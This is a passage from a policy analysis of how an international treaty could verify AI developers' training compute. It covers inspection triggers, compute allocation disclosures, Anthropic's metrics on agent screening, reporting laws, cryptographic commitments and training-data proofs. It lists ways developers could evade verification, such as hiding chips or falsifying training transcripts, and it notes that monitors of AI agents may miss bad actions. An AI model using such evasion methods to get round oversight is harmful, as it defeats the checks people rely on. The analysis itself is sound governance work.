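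Automatic triggers would make it less politically difficult to start an inspection, and no government would have to reveal its own intelligence, but a country could still refuse to admit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to calibrate the triggers. In the earlier calculation, with a factor-of-two error and a trigger at 3.1 times the cap, 40 models trained just under the cap would cause about two unnecessary inspections per round. That is tolerable if an inspection carries no accusation. The monitor could make this easier to believe by also inspecting randomly chosen sites, so that a visit would not reveal whether the data had raised an alarm.

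If a company's own published figures could trigger an inspection, the company could reduce its risk of being inspected by publishing less. A developer that knew the exact threshold for an inspection could also plan its training to stay below it. Triggers should therefore rely mainly on electricity, chip and cloud records that the developer does not control. Inspectors should use voluntary claims to help decide what to ask when they arrive.

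## Turning voluntary claims into declarations that can be checked

Inspectors can ask much better questions if the company knew in advance what to count and which records to keep. Northlake, the invented developer that reported half its true training compute, had no such instructions when it wrote its model card. To turn that card into a declaration a monitor could use, an agreement would have to add six things:

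| Addition | What Northlake would have to do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, and include every stage of training | An honest figure that is half the true one |
| Schedule | Report within 30 days of the end of each run | Publishing only when the news is good |
| Named model version | Give the digital fingerprint of the finished model | A figure that belongs to another model |
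| Retained records | Keep the training logs for an agreed number of years | Inspectors who arrive to find nothing |
| Auditor | Let an outsider recalculate the figure from the logs | A claim that rests only on Northlake's word |
| Penalty | Pay a fine if it knowingly gave a false figure | Lies that cost nothing |

The definition is probably the hardest of these to write. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguous counting rules create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for a standard that works consistently across companies and countries without discouraging safety work. For example, if a cap counted the compute used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer close to the cap might cut that training short.

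A schedule is easy to break if there is no penalty for missing it. In 2023, Google committed to publishing reports on all its significant new public models. CDT, an American digital-rights group, cites a March 2025 news report that Google had broken this commitment (CDT 2025). CDT warns that companies may be more tempted to break such promises as their models improve, because delaying a more capable model costs more revenue.

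### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal would add nearly everything in the table, though it concerns how a company divides its compute rather than the size of a single run. Companies would produce reports, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, in four steps.

The company begins by logging everything its chips do. As Dean and Larsen describe it, each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the period. An entry for customer use also lists the account, the model and whether the company later trains on the results. An entry for research lists the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. An auditor could follow these links from one small job to the thousands of GPU-hours that its agents later used.

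Before classifying the entries, the company has to convert hours on different chips to a common unit. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as its H100. If a company uses 1,000 H100-hours for safety and 1,000 B200-hours for making its models more capable, safety gets half of the hours but only about 30% of the computing. People and AI systems then sort the entries by purpose. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work even if it also makes them safer.

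Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures for a company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Software that watches for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
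| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share that counts as capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%. A company under a limit would want to keep as much of its work as possible out of that category. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore look for a definition that still slows progress when companies reframe their projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and the public keeps its access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

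The company then publishes its report, perhaps every two weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 100 days would span about seven of these reports, so outsiders might notice a change while the run was still going. Each report would contain:

- the overall division of compute and the rates for converting one type of chip into another
- the methods that the company and its auditor used
- known mistakes, discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate
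- descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random so that a project using twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear

The random sample makes large-scale mislabelling risky. If 10% of the compute a company put outside the capabilities category belonged inside it, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project, someone has to recognise it from a description the company wrote. The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample.

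Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen predict that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat, though they say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal. They propose capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027. If the 6% is also a share of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. That error is still far smaller than the error in outside estimates of training compute.

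In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) has the auditor check declared uses and look for undeclared ones, much as Baker and colleagues had a treaty monitor do. Suppose a company shows its auditor 100,000 chips, 15% of which do capabilities work, and conceals another 20,000 used only for that work. The true share is about 29%, even though every entry the auditor saw was accurate. Checking compliance with a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work therefore requires a reliable count of each company's chips, including any it rents.

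### Anthropic's three measurements

Two months before Dean and Larsen's proposal, Anthropic published three measurements of its own AI development and promised regular updates. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the values:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How much of its AI research and development AI does | Claude led 26% of the work, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% |
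| How well it oversees its AI agents | Its screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August |
| How it divides its compute | In one week in July, 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety, and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself |

The first figure is the most relevant to the fear that AI will soon build its own successors. But a researcher has to judge whether Claude "led" a project or only helped with it, and two companies could judge the same project differently. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which should make comparisons easier if other developers adopt it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could adopt them.

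The blocking rate is harder to interpret. Blocking one in 47,000 of a billion decisions means about 21,000 blocked actions in a month. The rate would fall if the agents behaved better, but also if the screening missed more of their bad actions. A monitor would need to know how often the screening catches bad actions planted by testers.

The safety share looks like the easiest to check, since Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, but a careless reader could still misuse it. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, while the 4% that the company in Dean and Larsen's illustration spends on research outside the capabilities category is a share of all its compute. As a share of research compute, the illustration's figure is also about 6%. Anthropic's figure is conservative in that it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability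 work. However, it covers only one week, which may not represent a whole year, and a company could pick a flattering week.

Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies coordinate on slowing down, so the September values could later serve as a baseline. It also plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such measurements, but this is unproven because METR never finished its check of how Anthropic divides its compute.

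### Reporting channels that already exist

Companies already report to several authorities, each for its own purpose. The table compares four channels:

| Channel | What a company reports | Who sees it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Training compute, model size and data, plus a safety report on the most capable models | Mainly the EU's AI Office; some summaries are public | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
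| California's SB 53 | A safety plan, a report with each new frontier model, serious incidents, and risks from internal use | The public sees the plan and model reports; the state receives the rest | Up to $1 million per violation |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire about how it manages risks | The public | None |
| US securities filings | Audited accounts, major risks and other facts that investors need | The public | Fines, investors' lawsuits, and up to 20 years in prison for executives who wilfully certify a false report |

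The EU channel comes closest to a treaty declaration. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. The Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers who sign the Code also keep their model documentation for ten years after release. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these developers, including for incorrect or misleading information. A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion.

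The Commission's guidelines also define what counts as training compute, which includes, for example, compute used to generate synthetic data. The guidelines let a developer estimate the total with any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin would still matter under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a developer could report 8 × 10^25 in good faith for a run that used 1.04 × 10^26. Developers give the figures to the AI Office in confidence, so American and Chinese monitors could not read them unless an agreement gave them access.

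California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must generally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. SB 53 is the only one of the four channels that regularly covers unreleased models, but it does not require developers to report how much compute they used to train them.

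The Hiroshima framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, began in February 2025. Developers from different countries answer the same questions, so it is a plausible place to test a common form. Their answers mostly describe policies, and nobody audits them.

Securities law has the harshest personal penalties, but financial auditors check accounts and would not normally examine whether a company had labelled a training job correctly. Moving Dean and Larsen's reports into financial filings would therefore require new rules and auditors with new skills. It would also leave out private companies that do not have to file.

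### Publishing a fingerprint before anyone asks

Many companies will not publish their training logs, because the logs would help competitors. A cryptographic commitment lets a company keep a record secret now without being free to rewrite it later:

1. The company runs the log through a public formula called a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. This string is the log's fingerprint.
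2. It publishes the fingerprint with the date and keeps the log.
3. If the monitor later challenges a claim, the company hands over the log. The monitor applies the same formula and checks that the fingerprints match.

Cryptographers design these formulas so that changing one digit in the log gives a completely different fingerprint and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint. A very short record needs extra protection. If Northlake committed only to a compute figure between 1.0 × 10^25 and 9.9 × 10^25, a rival could fingerprint all 90 possible figures and see which one matched. Northlake can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record and keeping that number secret too.

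A company can also open a small part of its records to an auditor. Under the scheme in *OVIG* (2026), a developer posts a fingerprint of the model states it saved at different points in training. An auditor then chooses some intervals at random, and the developer must produce states that match the fingerprint, so it cannot alter them after learning which intervals the auditor chose.

*OVIG* has the developer commit after training. The scheme in *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead fingerprints the model's parameters, the data and the internal state of the training software as training proceeds. Taking fingerprints during training is safer for a treaty, because a developer that commits only at the end has the whole run to prepare a false history.

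Neither arrangement guarantees that a log is accurate, since a developer can fingerprint invented figures on the first day. But the developer would have to invent them before it knew what the monitor would ask or what other evidence the monitor would find. An early commitment would have made it much harder for Iraq to adjust its growth-medium figures.

The monitor gets stronger evidence if it makes the fingerprints itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a monitor capture, fingerprint and date all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the jobs it declared account for that traffic. This could reveal undeclared work inside the data centre, but it would not show whether the declared work was allowed or whether another data centre exists elsewhere.

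### What proofs about training data can establish

A fingerprint ties a developer to a record, but a monitor also wants to know whether the record describes the training that produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets out ways to test this. The developer gives the monitor a transcript containing the training data in order, the training code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

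The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. The monitor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer lists, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint, since small differences between chips prevent an exact match. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50 of them. A monitor that repeats 50 segments at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one false one. If the developer falsified only five, the chance falls to about 22%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating 50 segments would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

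A test that needs less compute uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, an effect that then fades. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on small language models, including GPT-2. A monitor can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the developer says came just before it. With such methods, verification can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute.

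The memory test mainly catches a developer that lists data it never used. Under a compute cap, the monitor worries instead that the developer trained on data it left off the list. The monitor cannot test a model's memory of text that the monitor has never seen, so it would have to repeat segments of training.

A developer could also hide compute by starting the transcript late. It might secretly train a model for months, call the result a random starting point, and hand over an honest record of everything after that. Choi and colleagues would prevent this by having developers commit beforehand to the random number that generates the model's starting weights. The monitor could then generate the weights itself and check that they match those in the transcript.

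In 2023 these tests caught every attack that earlier research had described, but Choi and colleagues did not claim that the tests were provably secure. Any method that needs much less computation than the original training will almost certainly miss a change to a few items of data. That matters little for a compute cap, where only large omissions count, but it matters a great deal for a rule against training on specific material, such as instructions for making a weapon. The monitor must also see the data and the model's parameters, which a company is very unlikely to give to a rival state. Even a perfect proof about one model would not show whether the developer had trained another.

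### Whether disclosure or hardware should come first

Supporters of early disclosure argue that a treaty will work better if companies have already practised reporting. Dean and Larsen say that regulators could write rules faster if companies had already built and tested a reporting system. A year of reports every two weeks would give negotiators 26 readings from before the treaty's limit existed. A company that later exaggerated its starting point would have to contradict its own earlier reports.

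Some people inside the companies agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

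Sceptics reply that a rival state has no reason to trust any of this. An American auditor hired by an American company may satisfy American customers, but China would want evidence from the chips or from its own inspectors. The outside audits in the White House Accord have the same weakness, since the auditors report to the companies' boards. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are evolving faster than auditors' methods.

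Evidence from hardware would depend much less on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design, FlexHEG, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case would record how much compute a chip had used and what data it had trained on. By accounting for all the chip's operations, it could also support a claim that the chip had not run a particular computation. In another design, a large training run could begin only after every party to the agreement had approved it with a cryptographic signature. No prototype of this design exists, and its designers would have to decide what happens if a government doesn't respond.

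In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart. This is a good reason to fund hardware work, but it also means sceptics who insist on chip-level checks are asking governments either to wait or to accept a much more expensive agreement.

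The sceptics also object that penalties will make companies disclose less. A company gains little by volunteering an extra figure, and its lawyers then have one more statement to defend. The objection has some merit, but liability is clearly not the only reason companies disclose less. AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its training compute by 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

Careful drafting can reduce the problem. If the law requires specific figures on fixed dates, leaving one out is a violation, so a company can't avoid penalties by saying nothing. SB 53 already exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Dean and Larsen's published error rates would also help, because a company that reports 15% and says it may be off by six points has still told the truth if the correct figure turns out to be 18%. Penalties would still discourage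 claims beyond the required minimum, so an agreement should require the figures a monitor needs.

The sceptics are right that disclosure alone will not satisfy a rival that expects cheating, but most chip-level schemes need declarations too. A record of data-centre traffic is a long list of fingerprints, and the operator has to say which jobs produced the traffic before the record is useful for verification. States will therefore need standard definitions, logs and reporting forms whichever side is right about hardware, and companies can start on those now.

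Commitments are more urgent than the rest because they cannot be backdated. If developers began publishing fingerprints of their training logs this month, and kept the logs, the monitor for a treaty that came into force in 2029 could examine runs from 2026. If a developer deleted an embarrassing log in the meantime, the monitor would still know that it had existed and could ask what happened to it.
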